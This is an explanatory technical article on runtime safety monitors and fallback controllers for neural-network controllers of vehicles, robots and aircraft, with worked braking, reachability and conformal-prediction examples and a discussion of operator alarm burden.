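# Independent safety monitors for learned controllers and the human operators who oversee them

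## The controller, the monitor, the fallback and the operator

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or from trial and error, rather than from rules written by an engineer. It is usually a neural network, and engineers now use such networks to control cars, drones and robots. Nobody can yet verify one to the standard that safety-critical industries expect, so engineers often pair it with a *monitor*, a separate component that checks during operation whether the machine is in danger or the controller can still be trusted. The monitor may warn the *operator*, the person responsible for the machine while it runs. It may also switch control to a *fallback controller*, which is simple and keeps the machine safe but usually performs less well. *Runtime assurance* is the practice of checking an unverified controller while it runs and overriding it if needed. *Run Time Assurance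 for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists road vehicles, walking robots, aircraft, spacecraft and manipulator arms among its applications.

### Why a learned controller is hard to verify

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) had a single neural network drive a simulated car, handling everything from perception to motion control. The car has a top speed of 50 km/h and must reach a destination while obeying traffic laws.

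For ordinary control software, an engineer writes a specification, derives a design from it and checks the finished program against both. A neural network controller has no such explicit design. Its behaviour depends on numerical weights set during training, so an inspector who wants to know whether a self-driving car will brake for a pedestrian at dusk will find no line of code about pedestrians.

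Testing alone cannot show that a learned controller is safe enough, because the required failure rates are too low. Hobbs and colleagues explain that commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" event as one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to reach that total. For cars, the target is an accident rate comparable to that of human drivers or substantially better, and Terrosi and colleagues argue that road testing cannot feasibly demonstrate such a rate. Simulation costs less, but no simulator can cover every possible event.

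The controller also keeps changing, because manufacturers collect data from their vehicles and use it to train the network further. Established safety practice is to make few changes and record each one clearly, but further training leaves no record that would show an assessor which behaviours have changed.

Some hazards come from the computer that runs the network. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, point out that the usual software and graphics processors are optimised for average speed rather than worst-case speed, so a correct command may arrive too late. They also describe better-known weaknesses of the network itself, which can fail on inputs unlike its training data or on inputs maliciously altered in ways too small for a human to notice.

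Researchers have proved safety properties of networks directly in some studies, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that the complexity of these systems often rules out rigorous guarantees. A monitor seems easier to verify. To check whether the car can still stop before the nearest obstacle, it needs a distance, a speed and a braking model, but no information about road signs, routes or passenger comfort. Hobbs and colleagues say that verifying such a check gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work when the controller changes. Terrosi and colleagues dispute part of this, because the share of hazards a monitor catches depends on which hazards the controller produces. Hobbs and colleagues also say that engineers using runtime assurance still need some prior confidence in the controller.

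### Reactor protection and the Simplex architecture

Engineers separated safety equipment from control equipment long before there were learned controllers. A nuclear power plant has control systems for normal running and a protection system that senses accident conditions and starts the safety systems. The US General Design Criteria of 1971, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety*, keep the two apart. Under Criterion 24, as summarized in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *Criteria for Safety Systems* (1996), the protection system must still meet all its requirements after any single control component fails. Criterion 22 calls for diversity in function, or in component design and principles of operation, as far as is practical. Under a design standard from the engineering institute IEEE (1977), the operator is responsible for bringing the plant to a safe condition once automatic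 protection has started, and needs specific information to do so.

The software version of the idea came from a different problem, which was how to improve a working control system without breaking it. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory whose line manager refused a proven process improvement because the last attempt to modify the control code had halted production. The usual safeguard, several computers that vote on each output, did not help. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the improvement. If they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version makes the system fail.

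The Simplex architecture places a trusted safety controller beside the new software. All communication between the new software and the rest of the system passes through the safety unit, which can therefore shut the new software out. Replacement software first runs with its output observed but not used, and takes over only once that output has settled. To demonstrate the architecture, its developers balanced an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to insert bugs into the control software while it ran. They report that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. This result covers one laboratory device and errors in application software.

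In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the scheme to a deposition process used to make semiconductors. By 2001 Sha was presenting it more generally as a way of using simplicity to control complexity. Crenshaw (2008) describes the combined system as keeping the safety of one algorithm and gaining the features of the other. A neural network can easily take the place of the untrusted new software, and Nesti and colleagues did this for a pendulum and a small rover with a camera and a lidar (a laser range sensor).

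The people in the 1995 design are administrators, who configure the system and choose which variables to monitor. Sha and colleagues don't describe anyone whose job is to answer alarms.

### What each of the four receives and may do

| Role | Receives | May do |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Sensor readings and a goal, such as a destination | Command the machine until something overrides it |
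| Monitor | The state of the machine; in some designs also the controller's command or the network's internal activity | Raise an alarm, switch to the fallback, or both |
| Fallback controller | The state of the machine | Brake, halt or carry out a simple safe manoeuvre |
| Operator | The monitor's output and whatever other displays the system provides | Check, take over or stop the machine; in some designs also interrupt the fallback or turn the monitor off |

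Authors use different names for the two controllers. Hobbs and colleagues call them primary and backup, while Nesti and colleagues call them high-performance and safe.

The monitor has to recognise danger before harm occurs. Engineers define the *safe set* as the states of the machine from which harm can still be avoided. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but it is already outside the safe set because no braking can save it. A monitor that waited until then to act would be too late to prevent the crash. The next section describes the models used to decide when to switch.

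The fallback depends on the machine. A ground vehicle can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying and may circle instead. Designs also differ in how control returns to the learned controller. In Nesti and colleagues' system, the monitor returns control when it classifies the state as safe again. Other systems stay in fallback until a person has assessed the problem and released them, so the operator has to deal with every intervention, whether or not it was justified.

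### Warning, overriding, or both

An incident over Arizona in May 2016 shows how a monitor can both warn the operator and trigger the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice warned him of his altitude and then told him to pull up, and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times, but he could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A human was flying rather than a learned controller, but the monitor and fallback did the job they would do for a neural network.

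When a monitor only warns, the outcome depends on the operator's response. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers an operator who has to act to be part of the safety system. According to HSE's *Control systems*, designers typically assume that such an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may improve this to one in a hundred at best. These figures are planning assumptions for industrial plant, not measurements from vehicles, but they show how much operator error can reduce a monitor's benefit. If a monitor detects 99 of 100 dangerous situations and the operator mishandles one warning in ten, together they handle about 89.

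A monitor that only overrides removes that step. The monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' car triggers emergency braking by itself, which is quick but can be harmful when the alarm is false, because hard braking on a clear road risks a rear-end collision. Auto GCAS also acts automatically, but it alerts the pilot when a recovery begins and ends, and the pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or start one by hand.

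### What "independent" can mean

A monitor can be independent of the controller in one respect and share a weakness with it in another.

Separate code, unlike a second copy of the same program, protects against a programming error or a crash in the controller's software. Sha and colleagues observe that replication offers no defence against design errors. Nesti and colleagues run the network and the safety functions on one chip, in isolated virtual machines that may have different operating systems. They chose a single chip because separate computers add size, weight and power consumption that some machines cannot accommodate. A fault in the chip could still stop the controller, the monitor and the fallback together.

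Separate sensors protect the monitor from the controller's bad measurements. Terrosi and colleagues gave their monitor a lidar that the controller does not use, so the monitor can still measure distances when one of the controller's sensors is blinded. Separate training data matters when the monitor is also a trained model, because if both networks learned only from recordings of dry roads, neither has encountered snow.

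Differences in code don't protect against a mistake in a shared specification. If the requirements document gives too short a stopping distance for wet roads, two programs that follow it will both brake too late. Separate specifications reduce that risk, and separate teams reduce the chance that both programs are based on the same misunderstanding.

Nuclear engineers call the simultaneous loss of redundant equipment from one source a common-cause failure. *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*, written for the NRC by Oak Ridge researchers, groups the technical defences by how different the technology is: analog beside digital equipment, then two distinct kinds of digital device, then two makes of microprocessor. According to the foreword, plant owners typically concluded that differences between people were the form of diversity least likely to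 cause regulatory uncertainty, because the regulator had not documented which combinations it would accept. Calling a monitor "independent" on a data sheet therefore tells a buyer little until the supplier says what technology and people it shares with the controller.

### One operator and ten vehicles

The later calculations assume that one operator supervises ten vehicles, all driven by the same learned policy, and that a monitor checks each vehicle once a second. That makes 36,000 checks an hour and 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. The monthly figures below are invented to illustrate the terms.

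The *base rate* is how often dangerous situations arise, which in this fleet is five times a month. A *miss* is a dangerous situation in which the monitor raises no alarm, as when a vehicle heads for a low trailer that the monitor's sensor does not detect. A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when there is no danger, as when a plastic bag blows across the road and the monitor reports an obstacle.

*Coverage* is the share of dangerous situations that the monitor detects and, where it can act, averts. If a monitor that can brake faces five potential crashes, misses one, brakes too late in another and prevents the other three, its coverage is 60 per cent. A monitor that made the same detections but could only warn would have 80 per cent coverage, because only the missed situation would count against it.

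*Alarm credibility* is the share of alarms that are true. If the monitor raises 80 alarms in the month and four are true, credibility is 5 per cent. The false alarm rate, as Terrosi and colleagues define it, instead divides false alarms by all the occasions when the machine was safe. Safe seconds vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so a monitor can have a very low false alarm rate and still have very poor credibility.

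*Oversight burden* is the time and attention the operator spends watching, checking alarms and taking over. If each alarm takes 90 seconds to check, the 80 alarms a month take two hours, not counting time spent watching or driving the vehicles.

How many misses or false alarms are tolerable depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues compare lift doors with Auto GCAS. A lift that wrongly detects a person in the doorway inconveniences passengers, who could take the stairs, but one that misses a person may injure them. Unnecessary recoveries by Auto GCAS interrupt a fighter aircraft's mission, so the designers accept very few of them.

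A monitor may save the fleet's operator most of the watching if the operator can safely look away while it is silent. But if it misses so many problems that someone must watch all ten vehicles anyway, its alarms are extra work. The operator also has to keep track of the monitor's own status. Auto GCAS, for example, does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a supporting subsystem has failed, and it must alert the pilot when the aircraft is too slow for a recovery. Its pilots also choose between two protection levels, one of which gives up some safety margin to allow low flying. With ten vehicles, the operator may have to track the status of ten monitors.

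## Monitors that predict danger from a model of the machine

The monitor in a Simplex system uses a mathematical model of how the machine moves to predict where the learned controller's next command would take it. If the fallback controller could not recover the machine from there, the monitor blocks the command. The statistical warning scores in the next section do not need such a model.

### One cycle of the monitor

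The monitor repeats four steps at a fixed interval, often many times a second:

1. It reads the machine's state, *x*, such as its position and speed.
2. It receives the command, *u*, that the learned controller proposes.
3. It uses the model, *F*, to predict the next state, *F(x, u)*.
4. If the predicted state is in the safe set, *S*, it passes the command on. Otherwise it applies the fallback's command, *b(x)*.

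Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, state the switching rule in equivalent notation:

> command applied = *u* if *F(x, u)* ∈ *S*; otherwise *b(x)*

The rule works only if the fallback can hold the machine inside *S* from any state in *S*. Engineers call such a set *forward invariant*. Suppose the machine starts in *S*. If the monitor passes the command, it has already checked that the next state is in *S*. If it blocks the command, the fallback keeps the machine in *S*. The same argument applies at every later step, whatever the learned controller outputs. It assumes that the model is right and that the monitor has the machine's true state.

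### Braking before an obstacle

Suppose one of the ten vehicles in the fleet is travelling towards a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). It can brake at 5 m/s², and the brakes take half a second to respond. The fallback is full braking. With speed *v*, deceleration *a* and delay *t*, the vehicle needs this distance to stop:

> stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 10 × 0.5 + 100/10 = 15 metres

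The fleet's monitor checks once a second, so it has to predict where the vehicle will be a second from now and compare the remaining distance with the stopping distance at that moment.

| Distance now | Proposed command | Distance and speed after 1 s | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | Hold speed | 30 m, 10 m/s | 15 m | Pass |
| 30 m | Hold speed | 20 m, 10 m/s | 15 m | Pass |
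| 30 m | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 19 m, 12 m/s | 20.4 m | Brake |
| 20 m | Hold speed | 10 m, 10 m/s | 15 m | Brake |

When the monitor brakes at 20 metres, the vehicle stops 5 metres short of the obstacle. A monitor that only checked whether the vehicle was about to touch something would have let it continue. If full braking began a second later, the vehicle would still hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s (25 km/h).

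Checking more often also lets the monitor brake later. At one check a second, it must brake whenever the vehicle is less than 25 metres away and would otherwise hold its speed. At 20 checks a second, the vehicle covers half a metre between checks, and the limit falls to 15.5 metres.

In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues use the same test for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s and a maximum deceleration of 1.6 m/s². At full speed, the rover needs 0.2 metres to brake. They add a safety distance of 0.2 metres and another 0.01 metres for obstacles that stick out between two sensor beams, so the rover needs 0.41 metres of clear space.

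The safe set depends on the fallback as well as the machine. A fallback that can also steer around the obstacle could recover from states where braking alone would fail, so the monitor could leave the learned controller in charge for longer. Hobbs and colleagues call the largest possible safe set the *viability kernel*. It contains every state from which at least one permitted sequence of commands would keep the machine safe. Engineers usually use a smaller set because they can't compute the kernel for a complicated machine.

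### Computing what could happen next

The safe set for the braking vehicle is a one-line formula. For machines with more variables, engineers can either compute the set before the machine runs or test individual states while it runs.

Computing the safe set beforehand makes the check fast, but the methods scale badly and often produce a set much smaller than necessary. A monitor can instead simulate the fallback from the predicted next state and check whether it reaches a configuration already known to be safe, such as a vehicle at rest or an aircraft circling in clear airspace. This avoids mapping the whole safe set and works better when the surroundings change. Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer simulations are more sensitive to noise, and that a simulation checked only at separate moments can miss a violation between them.

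A single simulation also follows only one possible future. *Reachability analysis* computes a set containing every state that could follow, given stated limits on the uncertainty. Suppose the vehicle's speed is between 9.5 and 10.5 m/s, its braking is between 4 and 6 m/s², and its distance reading is accurate to within a metre. In the worst case, the vehicle covers 10.5 metres before the next check, needs another 19 metres to stop, and is a metre closer than the sensor indicates. The monitor must therefore brake at about 30.5 metres instead of 25.

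The worst case is easy to find here because it combines the highest speed, the weakest brakes and the nearest obstacle. When a vehicle can also steer or skid, no single combination is worst at every moment, so software has to compute the whole set of states the vehicle could reach. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, do this for a one-tenth-scale racing car. Their monitor computes where the car could go under the proposed command and where an opponent could go if it keeps its speed and direction. If the car's possible positions overlap an obstacle or the opponent's possible positions, a safety controller takes over.

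The calculation itself introduces error, because reachable sets are often curved and software commonly encloses them in simpler shapes that include states the machine could never reach. These extra states accumulate from step to step, which engineers call the *wrapping effect*. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that this effect causes premature switches to the fallback, and that the check is useless if the computer can't finish it before the next command is due.

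### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor either passes a command unchanged or replaces it completely. A *control barrier function* allows smaller corrections. It assigns each state a safety margin, *h*, which is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside it. The monitor then limits how fast the margin may shrink:

> rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

The function *α* is zero when *h* is zero and grows with *h*. The margin may therefore shrink quickly when it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all when it reaches zero.

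For the vehicle, a suitable margin is the distance that would be left after full braking, *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*), where *d* is the distance to the obstacle. For simplicity, ignore the brake delay and let the margin shrink by at most half its current size per second. At 10 m/s, the limit on the command works out as follows:

- At 30 metres the margin is 20 metres. The vehicle may hold its speed but not accelerate.
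- At 20 metres the margin is 10 metres. The vehicle must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder.
- At 10 metres the margin is zero, and the vehicle must brake at the full 5 m/s².

Distance alone would not work as the margin here, because the command changes the speed directly and the distance only through the speed. Ravaioli and colleagues describe a general method for such cases, which adds further inequalities until the command appears in one of them.

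The monitor chooses the permitted command closest to the proposed one. At 20 metres, if the learned controller proposes holding speed, the monitor substitutes braking at 2.5 m/s², half what a Simplex monitor would apply. If the controller is already braking at 3 m/s², the monitor changes nothing. With several hazards, the computer solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle, minimising the squared difference between the proposed and substituted commands subject to one inequality per hazard.

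Researchers disagree about how smooth this method is in practice. Hobbs and colleagues say that it eliminates *chatter*, the rapid alternation between commands that switching can cause, but requires more computation. Jäger and colleagues reply that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn the constraints on and off repeatedly, which also produces chatter. They add that the optimisation may have no solution when hazards conflict or the actuators are too weak, and that finding a valid barrier function for a nonlinear machine with limited actuators is still an open problem. Both groups can be right about chatter, because a method that is smooth under a correct barrier condition could still chatter in noisy operation. Jäger and colleagues argue for a switching design, but their experiments don't compare it with a barrier function.

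Some designs instead mix the commands of the learned controller and the fallback, giving the fallback more weight as danger approaches. Jäger and colleagues note that the two commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the averaged command can drive the machine straight into it.

### Returning control to the learned controller

If the monitor returns control as soon as the machine is back in the safe set, the learned controller may immediately propose the same dangerous command, and the monitor will take over again. If the model and the safe set are correct, this repeated switching can't take the machine out of the set, but it can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant. If each switch also triggers an alert, the operator receives repeated alerts about a single problem.

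Engineers therefore set a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. Phan and colleagues return control to their rover's neural network only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, about twice the distance it needs at top speed. The extra 0.4 metres is what the rover covers in five control steps at that speed. In their other experiments, they simulate the learned controller for several steps and return control only if the monitor would not have to intervene again in those steps.

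Another method is to set a minimum *dwell time* in the fallback. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier design from the group behind the delivery robot described below. In this design, the machine leaves the fallback only when the predicted state is safe and the dwell time has passed. The group requires a dwell time because rapid switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. A fixed dwell time is easy to implement, but it may keep the machine in fallback after it has recovered.

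Phan and colleagues say that in the original Simplex work, a controller that had proposed an unrecoverable command stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. Their *Neural Simplex* design returns control automatically and retrains the neural network while the fallback is driving. During that time the network continues to propose commands, but the machine does not carry them out. Software simulates each command for one step and penalizes the network heavily if the result would have been unrecoverable. The monitor switched to the fallback in 456 of 10,000 simulated rover runs.

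### Working with an unverified fallback

The Simplex rule depends on a trustworthy fallback, which can be hard to design for a fast machine or a group of machines. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement by checking a complete plan in every cycle instead of verifying the fallback in advance.

The learned controller proposes a command, and an unverified planner extends it into a plan, a sequence of commands that should bring the machine somewhere safe. The monitor simulates the plan and, if it is safe, stores it and applies the first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the calculation takes too long, the monitor applies the next command from the last plan that passed. For the vehicle at 30 metres, the stored plan might be to hold speed for one second and then brake. If the planner fails at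 20 metres, the monitor can apply the braking command it has already checked.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe if it starts with a safe plan and the monitor accepts only safe plans, however badly the controller and planner behave. A monitor could meet this requirement by rejecting every plan, so they also prove that the learned controller keeps full control under stronger conditions: all its commands are recoverable, the planner finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

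The design was tested in simulations of F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. The planner used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, while the Black-Box version kept them all at least 1,602 feet apart. The required minimum was 1,500 feet. With four aircraft, both versions were safe. The networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart but diverted them much further from their routes than the Black-Box version, which kept them at least 1,600 feet apart.

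With 15 aircraft, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet, half a foot above the minimum allowed. That margin is enough only because the monitor predicted the flights with the same model that simulated them. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an accurate model. In a separate robot simulation, they allowed for uncertainty by computing reachable sets, which took about two milliseconds on a laptop for seven robots. Those robots had simple linear motion, so the same calculation might be too slow for the aircraft.

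### A delivery robot on real ground

Jäger and colleagues (2026) tested a Simplex monitor on the same task in an idealised simulation, in a more realistic simulation and on a physical robot. The robot is a wheeled prototype for parcel delivery with a top speed of 1.5 m/s. It must stay within one metre of its planned path, because a larger deviation could take it off the pavement. A new command is due every 50 milliseconds.

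The fallback is a conventional path-following controller with two speed settings, 1 m/s and 1.5 m/s. It can recover from more positions at the slower setting but generally recovers faster at the higher one. How far off course the robot can be and still recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so Jäger and colleagues computed separate safe sets in advance for different ranges of curvature. This took about 100 minutes per setting on a laptop. During operation, the monitor estimates the curvature ahead and uses only the sets that apply.

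In the idealised simulation, the experimenters first used a conventional controller in place of the learned one and reversed its steering for three seconds in each run. In four sets of 1,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from the path. The monitor predicted only one control step ahead, which was enough because the simulation used the same equations as the safe-set calculation.

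The second simulation added wheel slip and sensor noise, and one step was no longer enough. On the physical robot, the errors were even larger. The table combines the published results for three fallback arrangements (each setting alone and both together) on circular paths of three curvatures. The simulation column covers each setting alone on the least curved circle.

| Prediction ahead | Largest deviation in realistic simulation | Largest deviation of physical robot | Interventions on physical robot | Violations of the one-metre limit |
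|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

Looking ten steps ahead kept the simulated robot within its limit but not the physical one. All three violations at that setting came from the arrangement that switched between the two fallbacks, although that arrangement had performed well in simulation. Looking further ahead makes the monitor intervene sooner, which leaves room for effects that the model omits. However, Jäger and colleagues chose the distance by experiment, and the original proof does not show that it is sufficient. Zero violations in 70 interventions is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4 per cent, if the interventions are independent.

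A neural network trained to imitate a human driver then drove the robot around an urban test track, with the monitor predicting 12 steps ahead. Over three runs the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path, and the monitor intervened briefly an average of once per run, not counting activations at the start and finish. This shows that the monitor rarely interfered with a competent controller. The tests with reversed steering are better evidence that the monitor protects the robot, because the network seldom came close to the limit.

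On this robot, the monitor always decided within the 50 milliseconds available. Over 81,749 cycles on the circular paths, its decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

### How the predictions fail

The robot's errors came mainly from a model that left out real behaviour such as wheel slip. The braking vehicle's monitor has the same weakness. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 2.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 25 metres to stop. A monitor that still assumes 5 m/s² will brake at 20 metres, as in the table above, and the vehicle will hit the obstacle at 5 m/s (18 km/h), even if the learned controller has not changed.

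Even a correct model can give a wrong prediction if it starts from the wrong state. Suppose the distance sensor reads three metres too high, so that it shows 25 metres when the obstacle is 22 metres away, and the monitor allows the command to hold speed. One second later the obstacle is 12 metres away, and the machine will hit it at about 5.5 m/s even if it brakes. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that components are still sending signals and that readings fall in a reasonable range, but a three-metre error would pass both checks. When a check does find a fault, some designs stop the monitor from acting on the bad data, which leaves the machine without the monitor's protection.

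Jäger and colleagues faced a similar choice when estimating the path's curvature. Using many waypoints smooths out noise but underestimates sharp bends, so the monitor may miss a danger. Using few captures the bends but lets noise trigger false alarms. They used the smoother estimate on the physical robot, but it still caused a brief, needless intervention when the navigation software replanned the route and the curvature suddenly jumped.

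The monitor also can't protect against a hazard that its safe set leaves out. Phan and colleagues tested Neural Simplex on a simulated insulin pump that should keep blood glucose between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre. Their monitor switches to the fallback, which turns off the insulin, only to prevent glucose from falling below 4. A controller that gave too little insulin could let glucose rise well above 11 without triggering a switch. The racing-car monitor has a similar gap because its prediction doesn't cover an opponent that suddenly brakes or swerves.

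Even a fallback that works as designed can be dangerous in some situations. Full braking is a poor response when a lorry is close behind, and a vehicle that stops on a railway crossing is still in danger. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two physically connected robots, where a sudden recovery movement by one could damage either of them. An additional check can block the fallback in such cases, but then the original danger remains.

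Simultaneous hazards may also call for different responses. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary. One design deals with the most urgent threat first, so it may avoid the ground and then cross the boundary. A design that considers both threats at once can choose a better manoeuvre, but it costs much more and takes longer to develop.

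Designers can guard against many of these errors by assuming worse brakes, larger sensor errors or more hazards, but each assumption makes the monitor intervene earlier. In the reachability example, the limit for holding speed rose from 25 to 30.5 metres. Suppose the learned controller normally begins to brake at 28 metres, which is early enough. The vehicle covers 10 metres between checks, so in at least a quarter of approaches the monitor checks between 30.5 and 28 metres and brakes unnecessarily. If each of the ten vehicles approaches 20 obstacles an hour, the operator would have at least 50 unnecessary interventions to check every hour, which would take at least 75 minutes at 90 seconds each.

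## Monitors that infer danger from data

The braking vehicle's monitor needed a distance, a speed and a short formula. No such formula predicts how rain will affect a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position from camera images. Similarly, a test pilot may fly an aircraft before anyone knows exactly how it responds to the rudder. Engineers can instead build a monitor from recorded or simulated data. It may check whether the controller's inputs resemble its training data, whether the assumptions behind an earlier safety proof still hold, or whether the machine's recent movements resemble those that preceded past failures.

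### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A network can fail badly on inputs unlike its training data, which engineers call *out-of-distribution*. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) trained a network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, to estimate a taxiing aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway's centreline. In each of 20 demonstration runs in a flight simulator, rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates deteriorated immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway.

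To detect such conditions, they trained a second network, an *autoencoder*, on the same clear-morning images. An autoencoder compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. It usually does this well for familiar images and badly for others, so the reconstruction error can serve as a warning score. Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data, or compare several separately trained networks and treat disagreement as a warning. Sinha and colleagues call such methods heuristics, because the scores tend to rise when the network is failing but are not guaranteed to.

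Engineers have to define failure before setting a threshold for the score, since no estimate is exactly right. In the taxiing study, a fault was an error of more than 7 degrees in heading or 1.3 metres in position. The experimenters did 100 calibration runs in varied weather and noted the score at the first fault in each run that had one. They used these scores to set a threshold meant to miss no more than a chosen share of faults. The calculation was similar to the one explained below for the flight-test monitor. In 900 further runs, the miss rate stayed within the limit at every setting. Even with a limit of 5 per cent, the monitor hardly ever stopped an aircraft that had no fault.

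An unfamiliar input can be safe. With the limit at 10 per cent, no aircraft left the runway, and over 80 per cent of those the monitor stopped would otherwise have failed. The other stops were unnecessary. A familiar input can also show a dangerous situation. If a pedestrian steps in front of one of the fleet's vehicles on a dry, sunny road, the image may resemble thousands in the training data so closely that the detector raises no alarm.

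Once the camera network has failed, the fallback has to work without it. A taxiing aircraft can brake, but a drone that lands immediately may come down on a busy road. In a simulated road crossing, Sinha and colleagues' controller always kept a landing place within reach. It slowed down before the road and crossed only when it found a path that could end safely on the far side. A version that started looking for a landing place only after its vision failed crash-landed on the road. Both versions had a perfect fault detector, so this experiment tested the planning rather than the monitor.

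### Checking the assumptions behind a proof

Engineers can sometimes prove that a learned controller is safe in a model of the machine and its surroundings, but the proof depends on assumptions that may fail in use. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues) proposes monitoring those assumptions directly.

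Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline with one sonar and looks for obstacles with another. A neural network steers it, and two other learned components interpret the sonar images. The proof assumes that the vehicle responds to commands roughly as the model predicts and that the sonar readings are accurate to within set limits. The first assumption could fail in a strong current, and the second could fail in murky water.

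Which assumptions matter depends on what the vehicle has detected:

| Assumption | Matters when an obstacle is detected | Matters when none is detected |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is in a state that the proof covers | Yes | Yes |
| It moves as the model predicts | Yes | Yes |
| Pipeline readings are accurate enough | Yes | Yes |
| The obstacle's measured distance is accurate enough | Yes | No |
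| The detected obstacle is real | Yes | No |
| The detector has not overlooked an obstacle | No | Yes |

The table follows Ruchkin and colleagues' explanation. Their printed formula swaps the last two rows.

The proof guarantees that the vehicle is safe while all the relevant assumptions hold, so the probability that they all hold is a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle is safe. The vehicle may still be safe when an assumption fails. For example, a current that breaks an assumption may push the vehicle away from an obstacle as easily as towards one.

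That probability is hard to calculate because the assumptions often fail together. A blurred sonar image, for example, can hide an obstacle and also distort its distance. Suppose each of the five assumptions that matter near an obstacle holds with 95 per cent probability. If they were independent, all five would hold 77 per cent of the time. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 75 to 95 per cent. Ruchkin and colleagues plan to estimate the dependencies from training data and simulations, but their paper does not test the proposal.

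### The flight-test monitor

Test pilots fly demanding manoeuvres partly to find out how a new aircraft behaves. The monitor described by Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, is meant to tell the pilot when to abort. It learns from simulated flights in which the aircraft's characteristics vary at random within a known range. During a flight, it repeats these steps every 0.05 seconds:

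1. It collects the three latest sets of measurements. Each set contains the sideslip angle, roll rate, yaw rate, sideways acceleration and the positions of the ailerons and rudder.
2. A linear model, fitted to safe simulated flights, forecasts the same six quantities 0.25 seconds ahead.
3. The monitor finds the most similar unsafe example and the most similar safe example in its data. Its score is the squared distance to the unsafe example minus the squared distance to the safe one, so a low score means danger.
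4. It converts the score into a *p-value* between 0 and 1, using the scores of simulated flights that became unsafe.
5. It shows the p-value to the pilot and raises an alert if the value exceeds the permitted miss rate.

The conversion in step 4 uses *conformal prediction*, a method that sets error limits by ranking a new score among past ones. For each unsafe simulated flight, the monitor stores the score from 0.25 seconds before the failure. The p-value is then:

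> p = (number of stored scores at or above the current score + 1) / (number of stored scores + 1)

Suppose there are nine stored scores: −9, −8, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1 and 2. The flight that scored 2 looked safe even though it was about to fail. If the current score is −2.5, three stored scores are at or above it, so p = (3 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.4. If the current score is 5, no stored scores are at or above it, so p takes its lowest possible value, 0.1.

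A p-value of 0.4 means that about 40 per cent of failing flights look at least this safe just before they fail, not that the flight has a 40 per cent chance of failure. The hypothesis being tested is that the flight is about to become unsafe. A low p-value is evidence against that hypothesis, so the warning is a high value, although statisticians usually treat a low one as the notable result.

The permitted miss rate fixes the threshold:

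| Permitted miss rate | The monitor alerts when the score is | Stored failures above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −3 or lower | 3 |
| 20% | −1 or lower | 1 |
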